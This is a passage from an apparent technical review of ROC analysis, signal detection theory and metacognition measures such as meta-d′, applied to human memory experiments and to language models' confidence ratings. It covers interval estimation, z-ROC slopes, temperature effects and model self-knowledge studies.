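By the same formula, having fewer failures widens the interval. If the 200 trials had been 190 successes and 10 failures, with the same variances, the failure term would be ten times as large and the interval would widen to between 0.61 and 0.92. Adding a thousand more successes would only narrow it to between 0.61 and 0.91, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ten failures.

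Strong models regularly make too few errors for the AUC to be informative. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol 172 examination questions, and it missed one. An AUC computed from that result would depend only on how that question ranked against the other 171. Four other models also disagreed with the answer key on that question, so the key itself may be wrong.

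In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash got nine of 99 trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.956. Averaging that confidence with a measure of agreement among repeated answers raised the AUC to 0.973, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086. Each wrong answer accounts for a ninth of the area, so moving one from the lowest confidence rating to the highest could lower the AUC by 0.11.

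When the AUC is close to 1, the simple interval may extend past 1, the AUC's maximum possible value. The usual fix is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that this gave accurate intervals in simulations with as few as about 60 cases in total.

Another approach is the bootstrap, which draws trials at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and then computes the AUC. This is repeated a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the range. The bootstrap needs no formula, but it can't make up for having too few failures. According to *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), which deals with predicting loan defaults, five cases allow only 126 different resamples. Some resamples may also contain no failures,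 so they have no AUC. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards these, while *Benchmarking decision models* avoids them by resampling successes and failures separately.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

The DeLong formula assumes that trials are independent. They aren't if the 200 trials are really 20 tasks with ten attempts each, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together and to get similar ratings. The formula would then treat judgments about 20 tasks as if they were about 200. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated sampling were more than three times the naive ones. A standard error three times as large would widen the interval for our table from 0.70–0.83 to 0.57–0.96.

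The remedy is to resample tasks instead of attempts, so that each time the bootstrap draws a task, it takes all of that task's attempts. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) does this for language models by keeping every output for a question together, and medical researchers do it with patients who contribute several images. A two-stage version also draws attempts at random within each chosen task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that this version was more accurate when each person in a study had written a moderate number of texts, but gave intervals that were too wide when each had written only a few. Anglin tested it on measures such as the hit rate but not on the AUC, so the finding may not carry over exactly.

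### Comparing two areas

Comparing agents takes a lot of data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 signal trials and 176 noise trials for each curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true areas of 0.825 and 0.90. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would have to attempt about 3,500 tasks to produce 176 failures.

That figure assumes a separate set of trials for each curve. Comparing two kinds of confidence rating on the same answers usually takes fewer trials, because a batch that happens to be easy or hard to judge moves both areas in the same direction, and much of that movement cancels in the difference. DeLong and colleagues designed a method for this case that estimates how strongly the two areas vary together. Reporting an interval for the difference is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

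### When only low false-alarm rates matter

Two very different agents can have the same AUC. One might give a high rating to 50 of its 100 successes and a low rating to everything else, while another gives a low rating to 50 of its 100 failures and a high rating to everything else. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but a user who can't tolerate false alarms can safely accept 50 tasks from the first agent and none from the second.

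The partial area captures this difference by measuring only the part of the curve that matters, for example where F is at most 0.10. The largest possible value is 0.10, and an agent with uninformative ratings would get 0.005. The agent that recognizes its successes gets 0.0525, and the one that recognizes its failures gets 0.010. Dividing these areas by the width of the range gives average hit rates of 0.525 and 0.10, which are easier to read. The curve has straight segments because we assume that the user picks at random among tied trials.

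Restricting the area to low false-alarm rates makes the estimate less precise. With 100 failures, the part of the curve to the left of F = 0.10 depends on the ten failures with the highest ratings, and *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) found that a curve drawn directly from the data is markedly biased in small samples at very low false-alarm rates. Software such as Robin, Turck and colleagues' *Package 'pROC'* (2014) computes partial areas with confidence intervals. The researcher should base the range on the false-alarm rate the user can tolerate and fix it before seeing the curves, because when curves cross, the choice of range can determine which agent scores higher.

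## Reading the shape of the curve, from memory experiments to language models

The shape of the ROC curve affects whether an observer does better with a strict or a lenient criterion, and it reflects how much the evidence varies from trial to trial. Memory researchers have measured this shape since the 1950s and still disagree about what produces it. Two studies from 2026 apply the memory researchers' methods to language models.

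### Turning the curve into a line

A z-ROC is the same graph with both rates converted to z-scores, so z(F) goes on the horizontal axis and z(H) on the vertical. If the evidence follows two bell curves, the z-ROC is a straight line. To see why, put the noise mean at 0 and measure everything in noise standard deviations. Call the signal mean μ and the signal standard deviation σ. A criterion at k lies k above the noise mean, so z(F) = −k. It also lies (μ − k)/σ signal standard deviations below the signal mean, so z(H) = (μ − k)/σ. Replacing k with −z(F) gives

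z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

The slope, 1/σ, is the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation. In the equal-variance model, the slope is 1 and the intercept is d′. A slope below 1 means that the signal distribution is wider, which raises the left side of the ROC curve.

The agent's six-step ratings gave five points, from (0.10, 0.40) to (0.70, 0.95). In z units, those two points are (−1.28, −0.25) and (0.52, 1.64). The best-fitting line through all five points has an intercept of 1.08 and a slope of 1.03. Because the slope is close to 1, the agent's evidence varies about as much on its successes as on its failures.

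For other slopes, the usual index of sensitivity is da (say "d-sub-a"):

da = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the slope, and da is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, da equals d′. The formula AUC = Φ(da/√2) holds for any slope, so two observers with the same da have the same area under their curves.

In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein checked the index on real people by running the same recognition experiment many times, changing how readily participants said "old" but nothing that should affect their memory. A valid measure should show a significant difference in only about 5% of such experiments, by chance. That was true of da at every sample size they tried, but not of d′ or the two other common measures they tested. Their version of da needs at least three points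 on the curve, so a yes/no answer is not enough.

### Equal areas, crossing curves

Suppose two observers both have a da of 1, and so an AUC of 0.76, but one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0.5. The bell-curve model gives these hit rates:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate with slope 1 | Hit rate with slope 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
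| 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 0.34. If the observers are agents judging their own tasks, someone who can accept only 5% of the failures would get nearly twice as many successes from the second agent, but the first would be better for avoiding rejected successes, if that is the main aim. The second agent is very sure of some of its successes and quite unsure of others.

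Calculating d′ from a single point would make the second agent's ability seem to change when only its criterion has moved. The value is 1.61 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05, 0.79 at 0.50 and 0.53 at 0.70.

Real curves can differ this much. *Memory's double take*, a 2026 study of visual working memory, reports two curves with fairly similar areas, 0.76 and 0.71, but slopes of 1.57 and 0.56.

### Why memory curves are lopsided

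In recognition memory, the slope is usually below 1. *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, 1994) reports that James Egan's 1958 experiments gave slopes near 0.7, whether words were shown once or twice. In *Testing global memory models using ROC curves*, Ratcliff, Sheu and Gronlund (1992) varied how long and how often people studied each word. More study greatly improved memory but left the slope at about 0.8. Ashby (2024) notes that bell curves would give this slope if the standard deviation were 1.25 for studied words and 1 for new ones.

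The slope isn't always so stable. Yonelinas cites a 1968 experiment in which it was about 0.3 for words tested immediately after study and nearly 1 for words tested nine items later. Studied items usually vary more, but Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Greater target or lure variability*, mention two earlier studies that found the opposite, one of short-term memory and one of eyewitness identification.

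Yonelinas explained the lopsided curves with a dual-process model, in which people can recognize a word in two ways. They may recollect something specific, such as its having been the first word on the list. Recollection either happens or doesn't, and it makes people highly confident. Otherwise they fall back on familiarity, which follows the ordinary equal-variance model. If R is the chance of recollecting a studied word, then

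H = R + (1 − R) × (hit rate from familiarity alone)

Suppose R is 0.33 and familiarity has a d′ of 0.42. At a false-alarm rate of 0.10, familiarity alone gives a hit rate of 0.19, and recollection raises it to 0.46. At a false-alarm rate of 0.90, familiarity alone gives 0.96, and recollection adds only about 0.01. Recollection therefore raises the left side of the curve more than the right. Yonelinas calculated a slope of 0.79 for these values. Raising only R, to 0.67, lowers the slope to 0.58. Raising R to 0.50 and the d′ of familiarity to 0.94 leaves the slope at about 0.79, so the model can explain why some changes in memory affect the slope and others don't.

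To test the model, Yonelinas had to measure recollection separately from familiarity. Six people studied two lists of words and then saw words from both lists mixed with new ones. In one test they had to say "yes" only to words from the first list, and in another only to words from the second. Someone who recollects which list a word came from will accept it only in the test for that list, while someone who merely finds it familiar is equally likely to accept it in both. The difference between the two acceptance rates therefore estimates R.

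With ten-word lists, people accepted 78% of studied words when asked about the right list and 22% when asked about the wrong one, so R was 0.56. With 30-word lists, the rates were 70% and 30%, and R was 0.40. The familiarity estimate was 0.50 for both list lengths. If recollection makes the curve lopsided, the shorter lists should have the lower slope, and they did, with a slope of 0.57 compared with 0.74 for the longer lists. From the acceptance rates alone, the model had predicted slopes of 0.64 and 0.76.

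This is a demanding test, because Yonelinas did not adjust the model to fit the slopes. But the experiment had only six participants, including Yonelinas, and the method assumes that recollection and familiarity are independent. The effect of list length is also in doubt, because Ratcliff, McKoon and Tindall (1994), in *Empirical generality of data from recognition memory receiver-operating characteristic functions*, found that the slope stayed constant across list lengths.

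### The unequal-variance reply

The rival explanation uses a single kind of evidence. Studying strengthens the memory of each word, but by different amounts for different words, perhaps because attention drifts. These uneven gains make the strengths of the studied words more variable, which widens the signal distribution. This explanation is plausible, but Spanton and Berry (2020) point out in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory* that nobody had yet verified it.

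John Wixted defended the signal detection account in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007). He accepted that both models describe ROC curves accurately, but argued that studies comparing them directly almost unanimously favoured signal detection. His account still allows for recollection, because in a dual-process version of signal detection theory one decision can draw on both recollection and familiarity. A confident "old" response therefore does not measure either one alone.

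In z units, the unequal-variance model predicts a straight line and the dual-process model predicts a slight U shape. Levi and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly found straight lines in recognition memory. However, Yonelinas had shown that this is weak evidence against the dual-process model, because a straight line fitted that model's own predictions with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and fitted the participants' data equally well. The U shape is easy to see only when recollection is strong and familiarity is weak. In visual working memory, z-ROCs are often U-shaped, according to *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*.

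Researchers have also looked beyond the shape of a single curve, to evidence from amnesia. *Recollection and familiarity deficits in amnesia* reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that amnesia greatly reduces recollection but has a smaller effect on familiarity. This would be expected if the two were separate processes, but the reanalysis estimated both using the dual-process model, so it is not an independent test of that model.

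Pratte and Rouder (2012) ran three experiments designed to separate recollection and familiarity as far as possible. They found that the estimates of the two rose and fell together, and that a single process explained the results more simply than two did. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* disputes the assumption that recollection is all or nothing.

A better test is to fit both models to one task and see which predicts performance on another. Jang, Wixted and Huber, in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, did this with yes/no questions and choices between two words, and the unequal-variance model predicted better. Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, had people pick the new item out of three. Under the unequal-variance model, a more lopsided curve means that the evidence for old items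 is noisier, so people with such curves should do worse because an old item will more often look new to them. Under the dual-process model, it means that they recollect more old items, so they should do better because they can rule those items out. The results of two experiments matched the dual-process prediction.

Dobbins concluded that the unequal-variance model is invalid. That seems premature because another forced-choice comparison favoured it, but the experiment shows that the two models are more than different descriptions of the same data, as *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* had maintained. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* offers another candidate, which replaces the bell curves with a different family of distributions.

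A curve can therefore be a good guide to where to set a criterion even if we can't tell what produced it. If an agent's confidence ratings have a slope of 0.6, its confidence may vary more on successes than on failures, or it may be certain about a third of its successes and have only a vague sense of the rest. The best criterion could be much the same in both cases.

### Does temperature move the criterion?

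Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely to be picked. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested whether changing the temperature works like changing the payoffs in a human experiment, which moves the criterion without affecting sensitivity. If so, c should shift while the AUC stays the same.

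Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in total. Two were instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow instructions, and the third was a base model without that training. Trials with correct answers counted as signal trials, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

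The criterion did shift, but the AUC also rose with temperature for every model on both sets of questions. The increases were between 0.07 and 0.15, far more than the 0.016 that Cacioli would have treated as no change. Accuracy fell as temperature rose. On trivia questions, the base model went from 59% correct at the lowest temperature to 34% at the highest, while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

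Temperature differs from payoffs because it changes the answers themselves. A payoff may change what a person says about a word on the screen, but the word stays the same. A higher temperature can lead a model to a different answer and turn a success into a failure, so the signal and noise distributions no longer come from the same trials. Many of the extra errors probably contain unlikely tokens. The low log-probabilities of those tokens make the errors easy to separate from correct answers, so the AUC can rise even though the model has learned nothing.

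A researcher can move only the criterion (c) by keeping the answers fixed and changing the cut-off on the ratings. Telling the models to be cautious did not work, because it moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity (da) by between 0.11 and 0.25.

The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, it was 0.78 for the base model, close to the usual figure for human memory, and 0.63 and 0.57 for the tuned models. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of noise to signal standard deviations by fitting the full model, and got 1.17 for the base model. The two figures should match if the evidence follows bell curves, but the slope implies that the signal distribution is wider, while the fitted ratio implies that the noise distribution is.

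The da values are also doubtful, and the AUC is the safer guide here. The tuned Mistral model has a higher da than the tuned Llama model (1.97 against 1.39), so Cacioli concludes that Mistral is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Mistral's AUC is lower (0.71 against 0.77), and under the bell-curve model a da of 1.97 would give an AUC of 0.92. Cacioli warns that sparse data inflated Mistral's da, yet even the preferred estimates, 1.45 to 1.59, imply an AUC of about 0.85 or more. The paper also prints the formula for da with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F), and it isn't clear whether the calculations used that version.

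In another experiment in the study, Cacioli measured the log-probabilities that the models gave to fixed answers. In most conditions, correct answers from the answer key scored no higher than the models' own mistakes, with a da of about 0. The correct answers did score much higher than randomly chosen wrong answers, with a da of 1.7 to 3.4. A model's own mistakes have an advantage because the model wrote them using words it gives a high probability. New words in a memory test have no such advantage because the experimenter chooses them.

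### Can a model recognize its own words?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* adapts a task in which people distinguish words they imagined from words they read. Six models, the smallest with 12 billion parameters, completed a series of word pairs. In some pairs the second word was present and the model had to copy it, while in others it was missing and the model had to make one up. The model then labeled the second word "internal" or "external" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. Words the model made up are the signal trials, so labeling a supplied word "internal" is a false alarm.

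In the first experiment, the models judged each pair in the same response or a few turns later, with the word still in their input. Every model recognized all of its own words. After a standard correction for perfect scores, the hit rate was 0.997 and z(H) was about 2.75, which gives

d′ = 2.75 − z(F)

c = −½[2.75 + z(F)]

Both measures now depend only on the false-alarm rate. In one condition, Gemma 3 12B called 52% of the supplied words its own, yet its d′ is 2.7, which would normally suggest excellent discrimination. The z(H) of 2.75 also depends on the number of trials. With ten times as many and still no misses, it would be about 3.4, and every model's d′ would rise by more than 0.6.

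When the hit rate is 1, every point on the ROC graph lies on the top edge, so the curves can differ only in how far left they reach. The z-ROC slope can't be estimated because z(1) is infinite. Making the task harder solves this. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* had a similar problem with a multiple-choice test on which the tuned models scored 97.5% and 94.5%. Cacioli recommends making the wrong options difficult enough to bring accuracy down to between 70% and 85%.

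Some false alarms in the word-pair experiment came from copying errors. When Gemma 3 12B did everything in a single response, it miscopied 63% of the supplied words. If it then called the second word "internal", that counted as a false alarm, even though the word it had written was not the one supplied. On the 53 trials where it copied the word correctly, it made no false alarms.

The second experiment avoided the ceiling by having the models complete 10 or 20 pairs before testing them on any. Each model did 200 runs in each condition. Most had a d′ of about zero, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. When it was told after each answer whether it was right, its d′ after 10 pairs rose to 2.28, but its type-2 AUC was 0.34, well below chance.

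Those figures do not show that feedback made the model less confident when it was right. Each short run tested only five words of each kind, so the correction limits d′ to 2.77, and 2.28 is not far below that. The average type-2 AUC of 0.34 leaves out perfect runs, which have no errors and therefore no type-2 AUC. It also combines the two kinds of words, which received different levels of confidence. For supplied words alone, confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without it.

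With feedback after 10 pairs, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.95, meaning it called supplied words its own more often than words it had made up. A model with no information about the source would score about zero, so Gemma must have had some information but used it backwards.

People doing similar tasks score well above chance but tend to mistake words they imagined for words they read. Without feedback, the models showed the same bias, correctly identifying 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. The cause is probably different, because a person has to rely on memory, whereas a model normally has the exact text of the whole conversation in its input, and its errors reflect how it used that text. The researchers also left the software's limit on conversation length at its default, so the software may have dropped the earliest pairs from longer runs. The model would then have had no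 access to those words, which a higher limit would fix.

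## Separating an agent's self-knowledge from its knowledge

An agent that is good at a task tends to have a high type-2 AUC on it, even if it is no better than other agents at judging itself. Comparing two agents' AUCs may therefore show only which is better at the task. Psychologists met this problem with human participants and developed meta-d′ to correct for it, and researchers have recently applied the measure to language models. Meta-d′ suits tasks with two possible answers, so open-ended questions, such as trivia, need a different measure.

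### Why a more able observer looks more self-aware

In a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, a neutral observer in the equal-variance model puts the criterion halfway between the two bell curves. An ideal observer also bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. Evidence far above the criterion almost always comes from a positive review, while evidence close to it could easily come from either kind.

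If d′ is 0, every answer is a guess, and confidence ratings could not separate the correct guesses from the wrong ones. With a larger d′, the observer makes a mistake only when the evidence falls on the wrong side of the criterion, and it rarely falls far past it. Wrong answers therefore mostly have low confidence, which makes them easier to identify.

Suppose the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than k standard deviations from the criterion. The type-2 hit rate, H₂, and false-alarm rate, F₂, are then the shares of right and wrong answers that get high confidence:

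H₂ = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

F₂ = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2)

The denominators are the observer's shares of right and wrong answers. With k = 1, an observer with a d′ of 1 has an H₂ of 0.45 and an F₂ of 0.22. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 0.59 and 0.14. Raising k from zero traces out the type-2 ROC curve, and the area under it grows with d′:

| d′ on the task | Right answers | Type-2 AUC of an ideal observer |
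| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four observers use their evidence perfectly, so their AUCs differ only because their abilities differ. An agent with a d′ of 1 and an AUC of 0.66 does as well as its evidence allows, but an agent with a d′ of 2 and an AUC of 0.75 could do better with the evidence it has.

### From Clarke to Galvin

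The type-2 curve goes back to Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner, who distinguished type-1 from type-2 judgments in 1959. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) credits them with both the table of confidence against correctness and the practice of treating each confidence level as a cut-off.

Putting H₂ and F₂ into the usual formula for d′ gives a "type-2 d′", but this assumes that confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. In 2003, Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore showed that the two-choice model rules this out, because d′ and the criterion determine both distributions, and neither is a bell curve. They also showed that the type-2 AUC depends on both d′ and the criterion, so an observer who favours one answer will get a different AUC from a neutral one with the same d′.

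The error in type-2 d′ can be large. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, calculated type-2 d′ for an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.95 when only the criterion and the confidence cut-offs changed, even with every hit and false-alarm rate between 0.05 and 0.95. With extreme cut-offs, it could fall below zero or rise above d′ itself.

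### Meta-d′, step by step

If d′ and the criterion determine an ideal observer's type-2 curve, we can also work backwards from the curve. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, ask what d′ an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually seen. That value is meta-d′. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute d′ and c from the answers alone, ignoring confidence.
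2. Sort the trials by which answer the observer gave and whether it was right, and count how often each confidence rating occurs in each group.
3. Imagine an ideal observer with some trial value of d′, a criterion in the same relative position (so that c/d′ is unchanged) and a set of confidence cut-offs on each side of it.
4. Work out how often this observer would give each rating in each group. For right "positive" answers, the chance of high confidence is the area of the positive curve beyond the high-confidence cut-off, divided by its area beyond the criterion.
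5. Adjust the trial d′ and the cut-offs until the observed ratings are as probable as possible. The d′ that achieves this is meta-d′.

For example, suppose an agent has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. Whichever answer it gives, it is highly confident on 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d′ that was highly confident on 45% of its right answers would be highly confident on only 6% of its wrong ones. The agent's figures instead match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, so its meta-d′ is 1 and its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5.

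The ratio meta-d′/d′ is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, meaning that 30% of the evidence used for the answer is lost by the time the observer rates their confidence. A ratio of 1 is ideal, though an observer can exceed it by gathering more evidence after answering.

Maniscalco and Lau tested the procedure on ten million simulated trials with a d′ of 2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence before the simulated observer rated its confidence. Meta-d′ came out at 1.07. The fitted ideal observer has no such noise but still reproduced the ratings closely, so meta-d′ measures how much information was lost but doesn't identify the cause. Confidence cut-offs that drift from trial to trial would also lower meta-d′.

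Fitting each answer separately also stops uneven cut-offs from counting as poor self-knowledge. In another of Maniscalco and Lau's examples, an observer with a d′ of 2 needs much stronger evidence to be confident in one answer than in the other. Its overall H₂ drops from 0.59 to 0.54 at the same F₂ of 0.14, which lowers the overall type-2 curve, but its meta-d′ is still 2.

Whether to use meta-d′ or the ratio meta-d′/d′ depends on the purpose. If two agents both have a meta-d′ of 1, their ratings are equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, which may be all a user cares about. But if one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2, the second agent's ratings use only half of its evidence, so they have more room to improve.

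### How well the ratio works

In theory, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ should not change when a task gets easier. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) tested this on data from 6,912 participants in the Confidence Database, a collection of experiments on people. None of the measures tested was clearly independent of performance. The ratio fell by about 0.08 for each unit of d′. The difference between meta-d′ and d′ did worse, falling by 0.17 per unit.

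The ratio is also unstable when d′ is small or trials are few, because it divides one noisy estimate by another. Guggenmos found that even among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had negative ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the shares were 4% and 10%.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets. To check that the measures were valid, Rahnev altered a few of the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point on some right answers and raising them by one on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering the ratings on 6% of the trials cut meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72.

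Rahnev then compared hard and easy versions of the same tasks. The type-2 AUC was higher on the easy versions by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, and meta-d′ by 2.5. The ratio was lower by about 0.2, so it removes most of the effect of ability but slightly overcorrects. Dividing the observed AUC by the AUC that the model predicts did a little worse, falling by 0.4.

When Rahnev compared the same people on different days, with 400 trials a day, the ratio's reliability was only 0.42, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. This is a serious problem for ranking people but less of a problem for comparing conditions within the same person. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (2022) reports that the ratio also changes with how people trade speed against accuracy, so a difference in caution may look like a difference in self-knowledge.

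Collecting thousands of short trials from an agent is usually easy, and doing so removes most of the instability. The overcorrection remains, so a small difference in ratio between two agents with very different d′ values is weak evidence of a difference in self-knowledge.

### Three language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The tasks were to classify a piece of text as positive or negative, identify whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and detect whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. Each response included both an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model did 20,000 trials of the sentiment task, where d′ was above 3 and errors were rare, and 10,000 trials of each of the other two.

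| Model | Task | d′ | meta-d′/d′ | Type-2 AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
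| | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all three models lose some of their evidence between answering and rating, but none loses more than about a third of it. GPT-5's ratio is practically the same on sentiment as on speech and writing, although its AUC alone would suggest that it knows itself much better on sentiment. DeepSeek shows the same pattern, while Mistral does seem less efficient on the two harder tasks.

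The two measures can rank the same two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUC than Mistral on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better because it has much stronger evidence, even though it uses a smaller share of that evidence.

Servajean and Servajean attribute the changes in AUC to d′, and the rank correlation between AUC and d′ across the nine cases is 0.9. Ties in the ratings probably also matter, because the models used the full five-point scale only on the sentiment task. GPT-5's meta-d′ fell from 2.77 on the sentiment task to 2.00 on the speech and writing task. With those values and finely graded ratings, an ideal observer's AUC would fall from about 0.88 to 0.80, about half of GPT-5's drop. The rest may reflect how coarsely GPT-5 rated its confidence.

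### Do warnings about risk move the criterion?

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models would act on their uncertainty. They repeated the three tasks without confidence ratings and, in some conditions, told the model that giving one of the answers carried a high risk. A sensible response is to require more evidence before giving that answer, which moves the criterion c.

GPT-5 did this on every task. On the missing "the" task, its c was −0.03 with no warning, −1.43 with a warning about one answer and 0.77 with a warning about the other. The other models shifted less. On the sentiment task, DeepSeek's c moved only from 0.21 to 0.14 with one warning and to 0.31 with the other, and one of the warnings about speech and writing had no significant effect on Mistral. Still, 25 of the 27 comparisons between conditions showed a significant shift in the right direction, although three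 of these shifts may have been too small to matter in practice.

A model could also shift its criterion by ignoring the evidence and switching some of its answers at random, but that would lower its d′. In 19 of the 27 comparisons, d′ did not change significantly, and in four more the change was too small to be clearly important. This suggests that the models mostly changed their answers on uncertain items. GPT-5's largest criterion shift is less clear, because its d′ differed by 41% between those conditions.

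These results look better than those in Cacioli's study of temperature, where telling small models to be cautious on factual questions barely moved c. The models here were larger, and the warnings told them which answer to be careful about. A model that must answer an open question, and is told only to be cautious, has no obvious safer answer to give.

### An information measure for open questions

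Meta-d′ needs a d′ for the task itself, which requires a choice between two answers. An open question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" has no such choice. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* originally applied meta-d′ to such questions by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is always close to 1. The remaining variation in the ratio almost perfectly followed the slope of the z-ROC, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so it reflected the shape of the curve rather than how well the models used their evidence.

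The latest version of the study, from July 2026, replaces the ratio with a measure based on work by Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It asks how much of our uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we see the confidence rating:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct), the entropy of correctness, measures in bits the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If a share p of the answers is right, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when half are right and 0 when all or none are. The numerator, mutual information, is the average number of bits by which the rating reduces this uncertainty.

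The agent with six-step ratings from earlier, whose AUC was 0.764, succeeded on 100 of 200 tasks, so H is 1 bit. It succeeded on 80% of the tasks it rated 6, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and on 14% of those it rated 1, which leaves 0.59 bits. The average remaining uncertainty over all 200 tasks is 0.83 bits. The ratings therefore remove 0.17 bits, so meta-I₂ᵣ is 0.17.

The measure doesn't assume bell-curve distributions and works with any number of possible answers. In a small sample, it comes out too high because confidence and correctness match a little by chance. Cacioli estimates this excess by shuffling the ratings 2,000 times, then subtracts it.

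Meta-I₂ᵣ still depends on ability, although Cacioli describes it as a measure of efficiency, because dividing by H(correct) adjusts only for the overall success rate. For the ideal observers at the start of this section, meta-I₂ᵣ is about 0.06 with a d′ of 1 and 0.19 with a d′ of 2, although both use all of their evidence. On Cacioli's data, it ranks the models in the same order as the type-2 AUC. Researchers therefore still have no good way to separate self-knowledge from knowledge on open questions, and the safest comparisons are between agents with similar accuracy on the same questions.

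### What survived a corrected scorer

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses the trials from Cacioli's temperature study and adds a fourth model, Gemma 2 9B, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli checked the original scorer against 1,200 human judgments and found that its trouble with long answers had made it miss 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models write longer answers than others.

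The new scorer also accepts a correct answer inside a longer one, which raised the models' measured accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points. The study's most striking finding, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, did not hold with the corrected labels. Earlier versions had reported a perfect reverse ranking on TriviaQA. The rank correlation there is now −0.80, which means little with four models, and it is zero on the other question set, Natural Questions. Mistral had seemed the least accurate model and the one with the most informative confidence. With the corrected labels, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 43% to 56%, and its meta-I₂ᵣ fell from 0.33 to 0.21, third of the four models.

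Several other findings held up:

- The most informative model on TriviaQA, the Llama base model, still has about twice the meta-I₂ᵣ of the least informative, Gemma (0.30 against 0.15).
- Confidence is least informative on science and technology questions, now for all four models.
- Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy falls, but meta-I₂ᵣ barely changes for three of the four models.
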